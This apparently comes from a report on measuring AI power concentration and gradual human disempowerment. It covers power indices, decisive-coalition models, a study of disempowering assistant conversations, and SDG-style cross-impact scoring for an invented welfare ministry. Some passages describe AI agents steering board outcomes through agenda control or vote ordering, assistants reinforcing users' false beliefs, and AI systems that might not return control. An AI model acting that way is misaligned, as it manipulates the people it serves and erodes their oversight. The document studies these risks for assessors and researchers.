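*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader measure. It draws on the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. On this view power is a relationship, so a single number for a company's total power makes little sense. The index would instead describe each relationship along several dimensions. One such relationship is between a supplier of agents and the welfare ministry, where the supplier wants the ministry to renew its contract.

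| Dimension | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources A can use | Software the ministry relies on |
| Means | How A uses them | A threat to withdraw support |
| Scope | Which of B's actions A can affect | Renewing the contract |
| Degree | How much A changes the chance of that action | From 40% to 90%, an invented figure |
| Cost to A | What exerting influence costs A | Lost goodwill |
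| Cost to B | What complying costs B | Higher fees |

They also measure the domain of power, which is how many others are subject to it, by counting relationships. They start with four groups: the technology sector, governments, universities and civil society. Each can influence the other three, which makes 12 relationships. Assessing each relationship on six dimensions produces 72 entries.

None of these entries has a measured value. The proposal covers the theoretical framework, which is the first of ten steps in a standard handbook for building such indices. Kim and colleagues recommend a Delphi study to choose the indicators and data. They argue that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups, citing cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the spread of capable models. But those trends concern the bases of power, and the paper lists reducing power to resources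 among the common mistakes. A fair test would need evidence on the degree of power, such as whether governments now make different decisions because of what AI companies want.

The four groups are also too broad to show concentration within the technology sector, since they put start-ups in the same group as the largest companies. Kim and colleagues recognize this and suggest that a final version could split the sector into, say, ten parts. Some disparities should remain, because a government should have more power than a company to make regulations.

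For now the proposal is most useful as a checklist. An assessor using it on the welfare contract would check whether the ministry could refuse, which market share does not show.

### A small set of indicators

An assessor in the invented country could begin with five suspected links, each with an indicator and an observation that would count against it.

| Suspected link | Indicator | What would count against it |
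|---|---|---|
| More AI use leaves customers with fewer real choices | HHI for each type of decision, and the time and cost of changing supplier | AI use rises while the HHI holds steady or falls and customers switch quickly |
| More AI use strengthens whoever controls scarce inputs | The largest supplier's share at each step, and the time needed to replace it | Buyers replace a lost supplier without a long interruption |
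| A larger market share brings political influence | How often final rules move toward a supplier's position when the regulator first opposed it | Suppliers win no more often after their share grows |
| Dependence on a supplier weakens the checks on it | How often the supplier obeys costly orders from courts and regulators, and how quickly | Compliance stays as high as dependence grows |
| AI answers concentrate attention on fewer news outlets | HHI of outlets' readership, before and after people start using AI for news | Readership stays as spread out among heavy AI users as among others |

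Lobbying spending is easier to count than changes in rules, but it measures effort rather than political influence, and it may rise because a company keeps losing. For the checks on suppliers, the assessor could add published governance scores. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) introduces an AI Pluralism Index that scores individual providers from public evidence and has explicit methods for handling what is unknown. Such scores can show whether a company has procedures for outside scrutiny, but the country's court records are better evidence of whether it obeys orders it dislikes.

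The assessor should fix the market definitions before collecting data, to avoid choosing ones that produce a desired result. With the figures available in 2026, AI looks concentrated when measured by packaging or the nationality of developers, but not when measured by model releases by firm. Each indicator also needs a comparison, because an industry can become more concentrated for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, the assessor could compare agencies that adopted AI agents early with similar ones that adopted them late.

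## Measuring whether people are losing influence over decisions

Citizens can lose influence over decisions made by AI agents even when many suppliers compete to provide those agents, because a claimant has no say in which supplier a ministry picks or how that supplier's agents decide. To measure that loss, an assessor first needs an explanation of why institutions pay attention to ordinary people.

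### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, give one such account. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions serve people partly because people control them openly, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot function without people. For example, a state that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens employed, and a ministry has to give orders that its staff will carry out.
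2. AI can replace human work and thinking a little at a time. As it does, institutions need people less, and they have less reason to serve them.
3. The open controls can weaken too. People who earn less, for instance, have less influence as customers.
4. Some institutions already reward outcomes that people do not want, and AI may pursue those outcomes more aggressively than people did.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Economic power shapes culture and politics, and changes in culture alter how people vote and spend.
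6. The result could be a loss of influence that nobody can in practice reverse.

The argument depends largely on the claim that institutions serve people because they need them, which is only partly true. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, whose labor they do not need. Pensioners vote, and the law protects what the state owes them, so such controls can apparently do a good deal to protect people's interests by themselves. The argument therefore holds only if AI also weakens these controls, and there is less evidence for that than for AI's ability to replace labor.

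Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument by Kulveit and colleagues leaves out much of what social scientists know about how societies respond to technology. Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback loops that worsen the loss of human influence, but many real loops counteract change, as a thermostat does. People who lose their jobs to AI might organize, elect a government that restricts it, or refuse to use it, and countries will adopt it at different speeds. Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

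People also act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not it is true. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, Jedlička argues, the expectation of very advanced AI could set off a social upheaval before any such system exists. The critique is therefore not reassuring, because instead of a smooth decline it describes a future that could branch, reverse or break down in conflict.

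Kulveit and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. A defender could answer that resistance needs leverage. A strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers, so replacing workers would weaken the feedback Jedlička expects. This answer works well for strikes but less well for elections, and it assumes that people start resisting late. If they organize while employers still need them, they may win laws that outlast their bargaining power. The dispute is largely about timing. An assessor should list both the ways people might lose influence and the ways they might push back.

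*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a more specific chain of events, in which institutions come to see human deliberation as too slow and delegate more decisions to AI. People's ability to decide then weakens until they can no longer contest the results. This is a conjecture about the world around 2049, and each step makes the next loss more likely, so Jedlička's objection applies to it too.

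No one can test such chains without first defining what is supposed to decline. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military AI alone. RAND, an American research organization, has proposed part of such a framework.

### Counting the groups that can settle a decision

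*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) starts from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. The paper proposes tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members the minimal ones have, and who those members are.

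In this model, people can lose agency in three ways. Human disenfranchisement means fewer people take part in a decision. AI enfranchisement means AI systems gain their own decision-making power, for example by becoming voting members. AI agenda control means AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

Suppose a board of five people in the invented country sets the rules for welfare claims by majority vote. Any three members can settle a question, and there are 10 ways to choose three members from five, so the board has 10 minimal coalitions, all entirely human.

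Suppose the government replaces two members with AI agents. People still hold three of the five seats, and no proposal can pass without at least one human vote, but the number of all-human minimal coalitions drops from 10 to 1. Of the other nine groups of three, six contain two people and one agent, and three contain one person and both agents.

The table compares this with other changes to the same board.

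| Change to the board | Members | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | All-human ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 people | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Two people leave | 3 people | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Two AI agents join | 5 people, 2 agents | 4 | 35 | 5 |
| Two agents replace two people | 3 people, 2 agents | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| An agent drafts the options | 5 people | 3 | 10 | 10 |

An assessor needs to know both the size and the membership of the minimal coalitions. If two people leave, the coalitions shrink from three members to two but remain entirely human. If agents replace those two people, only the membership changes.

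The drop from 10 to 1 can make the loss of influence look larger than it is. If the three people agree, they win however the agents vote, so the agents can change the result only when the people split two to one. Two agents running on the same model would probably vote alike, and would then decide any split vote. If each person voted by tossing a coin, the people would split 75% of the time, but real colleagues split less often. If they were unanimous in 80% of votes, the agents could decide at most the other 20%. An assessor who reports the coalition count should therefore also report the voting record.

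Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions when the stakes are high. The wording would matter a lot. A rule that most members must be human would allow the board with two agents. A rule that every decision needs at least two human votes would be stricter, because one person and two agents could no longer pass a proposal. The agents could still block a proposal that only two people supported.

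The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far a society is from that point. But this end state is an imperfect marker of lost human influence, and the membership of the coalitions is a better guide. One human dictator would satisfy the definition without any AI. A board of five AI agents would not, because it would still have 10 minimal coalitions even though no person had a vote.

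### When AI only drafts the options

In the last row of the table, the board is human again, but an AI agent prepares the list of options. Suppose the board wants to shorten delays, and the agent lists two software packages but leaves out hiring more caseworkers, which four of the five members would have preferred. All 10 minimal coalitions are still human, but none of them can choose to hire. The count stays at 10 out of 10 because it only measures who can choose among the listed options, regardless of who prepared the list.

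Leaving an option out is not even necessary. Suppose the list is complete, with hiring, software and longer opening hours, and the members rank them like this:

- Two members prefer hiring to software and software to longer hours.
- Two prefer software to longer hours and longer hours to hiring.
- One prefers longer hours to hiring and hiring to software.

Hiring then beats software by 3 votes to 2, software beats longer hours by 4 to 1, and longer hours beat hiring by 3 to 2. If the board votes on two options first and puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. An agent that sets the order of the votes can therefore get any of the three results without casting a vote or hiding anything.

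Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three routes in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), because people would not know about options that AI had excluded. Boudreaux writes down ideas before asking a model anything. A board's members, or an outside panel, could likewise list options before seeing the agent's list. The assessor could then count how many of their options the agent had left out and how often the board adopted one of the omitted options. The board could also occasionally vote on the same options in a different sequence to test the effect of order.

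The interview also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. The override rate is the easiest to record but hard to interpret. Caseworkers who override 2% of recommendations are making no mistakes if those are the only wrong ones, but if 10% are wrong, they are missing at least four out of five errors. The ministry could find out which is closer to the truth by planting some recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many the caseworkers catch.

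### Evidence from conversations with an AI assistant

Votes and overrides do not cover the private decisions people make after asking an AI assistant for advice. The first large study of such decisions, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026), analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote the gradual disempowerment argument.

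They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgments that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, which they divided into three kinds:

- Reality distortion potential, for example when the assistant confirms a user's belief in a government plot.
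- Value judgment distortion potential, for example when a user lets the assistant decide who is right in a quarrel.
- Action distortion potential, for example when the assistant writes a user's messages to a partner word for word.

A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining conversations for each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human rater's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

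Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The rate of moderate or severe cases was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% in those about health, but below 1% in those about software development, which made up some 40% of all use. An average over all conversations would hide most of this difference.

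The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some went on to end relationships or file documents because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values. Some regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because a user who regrets a message may never return to the chat to mention it.

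Sharma and colleagues tracked the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary chats. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward personal topics does not fully explain the increase. However, people who rate conversations are not typical users. They may also have complained less about simple mistakes as models improved, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any single cause.

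Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to reduce their influence. Satisfaction may therefore rise as influence falls, so an assessor should not treat it as evidence that people are keeping their influence.

Even perfect data of this kind would be about individuals, not society. The study covers one company's users and does not follow anyone across conversations. More importantly, many decisions that affect people involve no conversation with them. A claimant in the invented country could be well informed, know exactly what matters to them and never use a chatbot, and still have no influence over the agent that rejects their claim. Sharma and colleagues recognize that gradual disempowerment could occur with or without much situational disempowerment. They suggest the two could be connected if teams of people and AI assistants outcompete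 people working alone, and the teams' work no longer reflects what their members value. Researchers cannot test that idea with the conversation data.

### Measuring how much people delegate

Delegation is easier to measure than influence, and the companies that build AI are among the most advanced cases of it. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, according to a Chinese news report (界面, *Anthropic披露AI发展指标*, 2026). Anthropic reported in its post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led under 1% of the work in February, and that the company's models had done the rating.

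A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, and the invented country's government would be wise to collect a similar figure for its own decisions. But this increase alone does not show that Anthropic's researchers have lost influence over their work. They chose to hand over the work and still supervise it, and they may have gained time to think about what to study next.

It helps to separate deciding what to do from deciding how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Experts may delegate more because they can state precisely what they want, in which case they can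 delegate heavily and still keep firm control. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar division in research, where Claude matched skilled people at carrying out specified experiments but was worse at choosing goals.

Broad measures of AI use don't distinguish between handing over a routine task and handing over a consequential decision. In its Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) classified 52% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 as augmentation, in which a person and Claude work on a task together, and 45% as automation, in which the person hands the task over. Asking Claude to translate a menu and letting it reject a job applicant could both count as automation. For each type of decision, an assessor would learn more by recording who sets the goal, who lists the options, who chooses among them and who can reverse the choice. An increase in how often AI sets the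 goal would be more worrying than an equal increase in how often it carries out the task.

### Testing whether people could take decisions back

People often delegate without losing influence in a worrying way. Patients follow their doctors' advice, and drivers who use satellite navigation forget how to read a map. Sharma and colleagues do not count either as disempowering in itself, because disempowerment depends on whether people still see the world accurately and act on their own values. At the level of society, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that delegation is not permanent disempowerment as long as people keep effective rights to decide, ways to replace the system they delegate to, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

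Whether delegation is willing also depends on the people it affects. The ministry may be willing to let agents decide claims, but the claimants bear the consequences and may have had no say. An assessor could check whether claimants know that an agent decided their case, whether they can have a person decide it instead, and whether those who ask for a person wait much longer. The wait matters because claimants who need the money for rent have little choice if a human decision takes six months longer.

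Boudreaux gives three reasons why a society might be unable to take decisions back. The AI systems in control might not return them, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing the systems might be too costly and complex. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and each of these obstacles suggests a test for the invented country:

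- To test authority, the ministry could establish who has the legal right to switch the agents off, whether the supplier's contract allows it, and whether an official can actually do it on the day.
- To test skill, caseworkers could decide a sample of old claims without any AI, and reviewers who did not know who had decided each claim could compare the results with decisions from before the agents arrived.
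- To test cost, the ministry could switch the agents off for a month in a few randomly chosen offices and measure the backlog, the errors and the time it takes to return to normal.

The third test matters more as delegation grows, because switching off the agents then adds more to people's workload. If agents decide a share *d* of the cases, people decide the remaining 1 − *d*. After a switch-off, people have to decide every case, which multiplies their workload by 1/(1 − *d*). The table shows this multiplier for the invented country's illustrative levels of AI use, with and without its rule on human approval.

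| Share decided by agents | Extra work for staff after a switch-off |
|---|---|
| 10% (now) | 11% |
| 20% (in ten years, rule kept) | 25% |
| 50% (in ten years, rule dropped) | 100% |

Staff could probably absorb 25% more work for a while with overtime, but hardly twice as much. The calculation assumes that the ministry employs only enough people for the cases they still decide, and that they are as good at the job as before. The burden would be heavier if their skills had faded, a case that a later simulation of skilled staff covers.

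Waiting for skill to decline before acting could be a mistake. Researchers at MIT have modeled how accurate AI agents can reduce people's incentive to learn and so erode a community's shared general knowledge. In their model, moderately accurate AI can make people better off, but very accurate AI can leave them worse off. The model also has a tipping point, because people must keep working to sustain shared knowledge. Assessors cannot use a theoretical model to locate that point for a real welfare office, but the possibility of one is a reason to repeat the skill test every year and to respond to a steady decline even while results are still acceptable.

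The switch-off test can easily give an overly optimistic result, because a few offices can borrow experienced caseworkers from the rest of the country for a month. That would be impossible if every office lost its agents at once. The ministry would have to forbid such loans during the test, or at least count the borrowed staff as part of the cost.

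## Scoring how each effect influences the others

Indicators can show that human skill and oversight are both declining in the invented country, but not whether one decline is contributing to the other. An assessor records such influences in a cross-impact matrix, a table in which each entry rates the effect of the row variable on the column variable. This rating, called an interaction score, runs from −3 to +3 on the scale that planners use for the SDGs.

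### The seven-point scale

*A draft framework for understanding SDG interactions* (Nilsson, Griggs and colleagues, 2016) proposed a seven-point scale because a plain plus or minus doesn't distinguish a mild constraint from an outright conflict. The examples below come from that paper, and the meanings of the points follow the later wording in *Mapping interactions between the sustainable development goals* (Nilsson, Chisholm and colleagues, 2018).

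| Score | Name | What progress on one target does to the other | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | Indivisible | Automatically brings progress | Ending discrimination against women gives them equal chances to lead |
| +2 | Reinforcing | Makes progress easier | Access to electricity powers irrigation pumps |
| +1 | Enabling | Creates conditions that allow progress | Street lighting lets more women attend evening classes |
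| 0 | Consistent | Has no significant effect | Better health care does not bring electricity to more homes |
| −1 | Constraining | Limits the ways to make progress | Climate policy limits how a country can expand access to energy |
| −2 | Counteracting | Makes progress harder | Boosting consumption for growth adds to waste |
| −3 | Cancelling | Automatically does harm | Full protection of a nature reserve keeps visitors out |

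The lowest score, −3, has different meanings in the two papers. In 2016 it meant that progress on one goal made the other impossible to reach, but in 2018 it meant an automatic negative impact, which could be quite small. Two experts working from different versions could therefore give the same link different scores, so everyone scoring the links needs the same written definitions.

The names also describe kinds of relationship, not sizes of effect. If street lighting enabled a million women to study and electric pumps reinforced farming in a single valley, the lighting would still get the lower score. Weitz, Carlsen and colleagues (2017) warn in *Towards systemic and contextual priority setting for implementing the 2030 Agenda* that users confuse the two. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) lists an alternative scale that runs from "strongly promoting" to "strongly restricting". This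 scale suits an assessment of AI better because the later steps add and multiply the scores, which makes little sense unless the scores measure strength. In the invented country, 1 therefore means a slight effect, 2 a moderate one and 3 a strong one. Even so, the scale is ordinal, meaning that it ranks effects without fixing the distances between them, so a +2 is not necessarily twice as strong as a +1.

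A score leaves out a good deal, so an assessor should ask four more questions about each link.

- **Is it reversible?** Some effects stop when the policy stops, but a collapsed fishery may take decades to recover. The invented country could end a contract for AI agents in a day and still wait years for its caseworkers' skill to return.
- **Does it run in both directions?** Car travel adds to emissions, and rules on emissions restrict car travel, but one effect is usually stronger than the other. Each pair therefore needs two scores.
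- **How strong is it?** With the original scale, the assessor has to note this separately.
- **How certain is it?** An expert who sees an even chance of −2 or no effect may be tempted to write −1, which readers would take for a mild effect that is sure to happen. It is better to write −2 and "low confidence".

### What the guiding question has to fix

In most of these studies, experts answer a question of the form "if there is progress on X, how does that influence progress on Y?" Weitz and colleagues stress that the question is about making progress on X, not fully achieving it. They also note that a fall in X may not have the opposite effect of a rise, so an assessor should not simply reverse the sign of a score when X falls.

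The question has to name a place, because how one effect influences another can vary from place to place. Bioenergy often competes with food crops for land, but according to Nilsson, Griggs and colleagues, farmers and foresters in the Nordic countries have benefited from having another market to sell to.

Each score also has to refer to a specific policy. Better energy efficiency may have no effect on inequality, but a fuel tax meant to improve efficiency can hit poor households hardest. *Situating Health Within the 2030 Agenda* (Helldén, Weitz and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the sign of the score depends on the policy. Access to modern energy gets +1 for child health if it replaces smoky stoves but −2 if it means burning more fossil fuel, so the average of −0.5 describes neither policy.

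Finally, the question should specify a time period, because the answer can depend on it. For example, better fishing gear reduces hunger in a poor coastal village at first, but after some years the village may run out of fish.

For the invented country, the question could be: "In this country, over the next ten years, without the rule on human approval, how would a clear rise in X directly change Y?" The word "directly" excludes effects that run through a third variable, as Helldén and colleagues advise, so that nobody counts them twice.

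### How one study scored a medical technology

Most scoring exercises concern a country's policies. Luttikhuis and Wiebe (2023), in *Analyzing SDG interlinkages*, adapted the method to a technology: small devices that test a patient on the spot, such as the rapid COVID-19 test.

Some of the researchers' experts first helped choose the SDG targets that the devices affect, with at most two per goal. The researchers then gathered published evidence on the 19 chosen targets. Each of the 19 targets could influence the 18 others, which makes 342 pairs. The two researchers and an assistant removed the pairs they considered irrelevant and kept any they were unsure about, which left roughly 100.

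Eight experts, including engineers who build the devices, health researchers and a specialist in the SDGs, then completed a questionnaire about these pairs. For each pair, they scored how the technology's link to one target would influence progress on the other. Pairs were selected for discussion if the experts' scores differed by more than two points, if any were negative, or if they showed a strong positive effect of +2 or +3. The experts discussed 28 pairs in two-hour focus groups, which the researchers recorded and transcribed.

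The discussions showed why some scores were hard to settle. The devices could take work away from city laboratories but bring diagnostic jobs to villages that had none, so their effect on employment depends on the place. The discussions also revealed a conflict between health and the environment. Cheap plastic makes the tests affordable, but used tests are contaminated, so health workers have to burn them. Recyclable materials would probably make the tests too expensive for some patients.

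This uses experts' time efficiently, since they discussed only about 8% of the pairs. But three people in effect scored about 240 pairs as zero before most of the experts saw them, and an unexpected link is quite likely to be among the pairs that look irrelevant. Also, all eight experts were based in Europe, although much of the benefit would go to patients in poorer countries.

An assessor of AI should make one change to the design and give AI its own row and column. The testing technology had neither, so the table could not show how society affected the technology. In the invented country, AI delegation is one of the five variables, so the assessor can score how regulators or unions might slow it down.

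### How a workshop in Somalia scored 240 pairs

In *Linkages between the Sustainable Development Goals and health in Somalia*, Adem, Nor and colleagues (2024) had people who knew the country score every pair of goals. In November 2021, 35 participants from government, business, universities and civil society met in Mogadishu for two days. They covered 16 of the 17 goals, or 240 ordered pairs, leaving out the goal on partnerships because the organizers thought it too broad to assess.

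The participants split into five groups of seven, and each group scored 48 pairs on average. They had fact sheets on each goal, based on a United Nations report. Each group discussed each pair until its members agreed on a score, then wrote down a short reason. At the end, the group checked its own scores, then reviewed another group's and marked any it disagreed with. All 35 participants discussed the disputed scores and voted if they still could not agree.

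Participants scored 213 pairs as positive, 20 as neutral and 7 as negative. Most of the negative scores were for climate action, because participants expected progress on poverty, economic growth, industry and cities to hinder it.

The second review is the best part of this procedure, because a group that has convinced itself of a weak argument has to defend it to people who did not take part in the discussion. The discussions also brought together specialists who rarely meet. But Somalia has very little data to check the scores against. Whole goals are also broad. "No poverty" covers everything from cash payments to new factories, and these would affect the climate very differently.

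### Who should give the scores

The two studies differ in whether people choose their scores before hearing from the others. Individual scoring, as in the medical study, reveals disagreement that a discussion might hide, because a junior official may not want to contradict a minister's adviser. But it takes a lot of work, since eight people scoring 100 pairs make 800 judgments, and the group never discusses most of them.

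Group scoring takes longer per pair, but people can correct each other's factual errors. Weitz and colleagues prefer a well-run workshop with policymakers and others affected, and argue that what participants learn from each other may matter as much as the scores. Groups can be small. weADAPT describes workshops at a university in Medellín, Colombia, where students scored five targets, sometimes alone and sometimes in groups of four or five.

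In divided scoring, each person or group scores only part of the table. Weitz and colleagues used it for their Swedish matrix, which they acknowledge was a trial run with limited resources. Four researchers shared 1,122 pairs, about 280 each, and wrote a note for every score that was not straightforward. They then checked all the scores together. In *Analyzing the contributions of transdisciplinary research to the global sustainability agenda*, researchers working in African cities each scored the targets of their own project. They knew those projects well, but people tend to judge their own work leniently, so someone else should review such scores.

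The Somali workshop combined scoring as a group with dividing up the pairs, which made sense for 240 pairs. The invented country has only 20, so each panelist can score all of them alone in about 40 minutes, and the panel can then discuss the pairs where their scores differ. The panel should include claimants and caseworkers as well as people who sell or regulate agents, because each group sees different effects.

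### Recording reasons, confidence and dissent

A score without a written reason is nearly useless to anyone who later wants to challenge it or compare it with data. *A stakeholder group assessment of interactions* describes a workshop in Cambodia where participants wrote one or two sentences explaining each score. The Stockholm Environment Institute's method, presented in Bennich (2023), also records a level of certainty. Nilsson, Chisholm and colleagues propose a fuller record that includes the source of the evidence, the place and period, whether the effect can be reversed, and who gains and who loses.

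The table shows an invented record for the effect of AI delegation on human skill.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Score | −2 |
| Reason | Agents take the routine cases on which new caseworkers learn |
| Assumptions | The approval rule is gone, ten years pass, and nobody reserves cases for training |
| Evidence | Interviews with managers, but no test of skill yet |
| Confidence | Medium |
| Reversible | Yes, but only over several years |
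| Who loses | Trainees, and claimants whose cases go wrong |
| Dissent | Two of seven experts gave −1, because difficult cases also teach |

Dissent needs its own entry because an average can hide it. If three experts score a link +2 and three score it −2, the average is 0, the same as if all six had said there was no effect. Voting can also hide dissent, since a score that passes by 18 votes to 17 looks the same in the table as a unanimous one.

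If the experts still disagree after discussion, Weitz and colleagues suggest making several versions of the matrix. Three disputed links with two possible scores each would give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, which a computer can manage. Ten such links would give 1,024, so the assessor should keep alternative scores only where the disagreement is serious.

### Why experts may find few negative links

Only 3% of the scores from the Somali workshop were negative. Helldén and colleagues report 2% for a workshop in Sri Lanka, and the Swedish matrix had about 4%. Yet Nilsson, Griggs and colleagues wrote in 2016 that there are probably as many conflicts between goals as synergies.

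In the guide by Griggs and colleagues, which drew on published research, 21% of the links were negative. Nilsson, Chisholm and colleagues explain that the guide concentrated on important links and left out most neutral ones, which raises the percentage. But this does not explain the whole gap between the guide and Somalia, because when neutral links are excluded from both, the negative share is 22% in the guide and still only 3% in Somalia.

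The wording of the goals is probably part of the explanation. The SDG target on farming calls for production that is sustainable and helps maintain ecosystems. Progress on that target therefore means farming without most of its usual damage, which almost rules out a negative score for biodiversity. Experts may also assume good management. Marine reserves can increase fish stocks and help coastal villages, but a badly run reserve can shut out poor fishers and leave them hungry. People invited because they work on the SDGs may also find it easier to think of benefits than harms.

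In an assessment of AI, the bias could run in either direction. A panel of suppliers might imagine agents that work as advertised, while a panel of safety researchers might imagine the worst product on the market. One remedy is to have everyone write down the best argument for a positive score and the best for a negative one before choosing. This takes more time, but people are then less likely to enter a zero carelessly or a plus automatically.

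### The scores for the invented country

The scores below are illustrative. Each score shows how the row variable affects the column variable, so the −2 in the first row under "Skill" means more AI delegation moderately reduces human skill.

| Acts on → | AI delegation | Competition | Skill | Bargaining power | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI delegation** | – | −1 | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| **Competition** | 0 | – | 0 | +1 | +1 |
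| **Skill** | −1 | 0 | – | +2 | +2 |
| **Bargaining power** | −1 | 0 | +1 | – | +1 |
| **Oversight** | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | – |

A positive score means that one effect increases another, but it is easily misread as "helps". The two meanings match only if every variable is worded so that more of it is desirable.

The row totals depend on how each effect is worded. If the assessor renames "human skill" to "loss of skill", more delegation increases the loss, so the −2 in the first row becomes +2. The row's total then changes from −1 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −4 to 0, and delegation appears harmless, although nothing in the country has changed. Every other score in the skill row and column would also change its sign.

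Every variable except AI delegation is worded so that more is better. The three −1 scores in the AI delegation column therefore mean that skill, bargaining power and oversight each slow delegation, not that they do harm. Names on the SDG scale such as "counteracting" would suggest harm, so the assessor should drop them and have experts use "raises" and "lowers" instead.

### Arguing about the scores

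Most of the scores have a reasonable rival, and some of the rivals have the opposite sign.

| Link | Score | Reason | Case for a different score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation on competition | −1 | Offices build their records and procedures around one supplier, which makes switching harder | +1, because a bigger market attracts new suppliers |
| Delegation on bargaining power | −2 | A strike does less damage if agents keep deciding cases | −1, because the few people who can supervise agents become harder to replace |
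| Skill on delegation | −1 | Employers with capable staff have less need of agents | +1, because people who know a job well can give agents clearer instructions |
| Bargaining power on delegation | −1 | Unions negotiate limits on the use of agents | +1, because higher wages make agents comparatively cheap |
| Oversight on delegation | −1 | Regulators stop agents from deciding cases they handle badly | +1, because people accept agents more readily when somebody checks them |
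| Oversight on competition | +1 | Regulators can make suppliers let customers move their records to a rival | −1, because the cost of complying keeps small suppliers out |

The alternative scores for delegation matter most because the three negative scores in its column are the only ones in the matrix that represent a direct restraint on the spread of agents. Each of them could plausibly be positive, and if all three were, every direct influence on delegation would either speed it up or have no effect.

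Experts are also likely to disagree about the effect of delegation on oversight. It gets +1 because agents can keep a record of every case, so auditors can search all the decisions instead of reading a small sample of paper files. Many experts would want a negative score, arguing that auditors will no longer know what a good decision looks like. That concern is serious, but the matrix already covers it because delegation lowers skill (−2) and skill raises oversight (+2). Counting it again here would break the rule about direct effects. A better case for −1 is that suppliers may treat their software as a trade secret, or that agents may decide far more cases than auditors can follow. The right score probably depends on the contract, so the assessor should record whether it gives auditors full access.

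A score of 0 needs a reason, as any other score does. Competition scores 0 for its effect on delegation, which assumes that agents already cost so much less than caseworkers that a further price cut would hardly change how many cases agents decide. If agents are still expensive, competition could lower their price and spread their use, and the score should be +1. The government would then face an awkward choice, because measures that protect it from depending on one supplier would also increase delegation.

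## Calculating indirect effects from the scores

The cross-impact matrix records only direct effects. Some of the strongest effects of AI delegation in the invented country may run through a third variable, and the assessor has to calculate those from the scores. The assessor starts by adding up the scores in each row and column. A variable's row sum is its net direct influence on the others, and its column sum shows whether the others together raise or lower it.

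| Variable | Row sum (influence it has) | Column sum (influence it receives) |
|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | −4 | −3 |
| Competition | +2 | 0 |
| Skill | +3 | 0 |
| Bargaining power | +1 | +1 |
| Oversight | +1 | +5 |

On these illustrative scores, delegation directly lowers the other variables on balance, and oversight gets the most support. But Weitz and colleagues point out that whoever is responsible for a variable with a high column sum has the least control over it, because a setback elsewhere can undo their work. A chief auditor in the invented country could do everything right and still fail if the workforce lost its skill.

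A column sum of 0 can also mislead. Skill receives −2, +1 and +1, which add up to 0, as if nothing affected it. *A generic network theoretic based model to classify SDG indicators* (2025) avoids this by measuring the strength of positive and negative links separately. With this method, an assessor would report +1 and −5 for delegation instead of −4.

### The Swedish study

Among the 34 SDG targets in the Swedish matrix, effective institutions had the highest row sum (51) and exports from developing countries had the lowest (−9).

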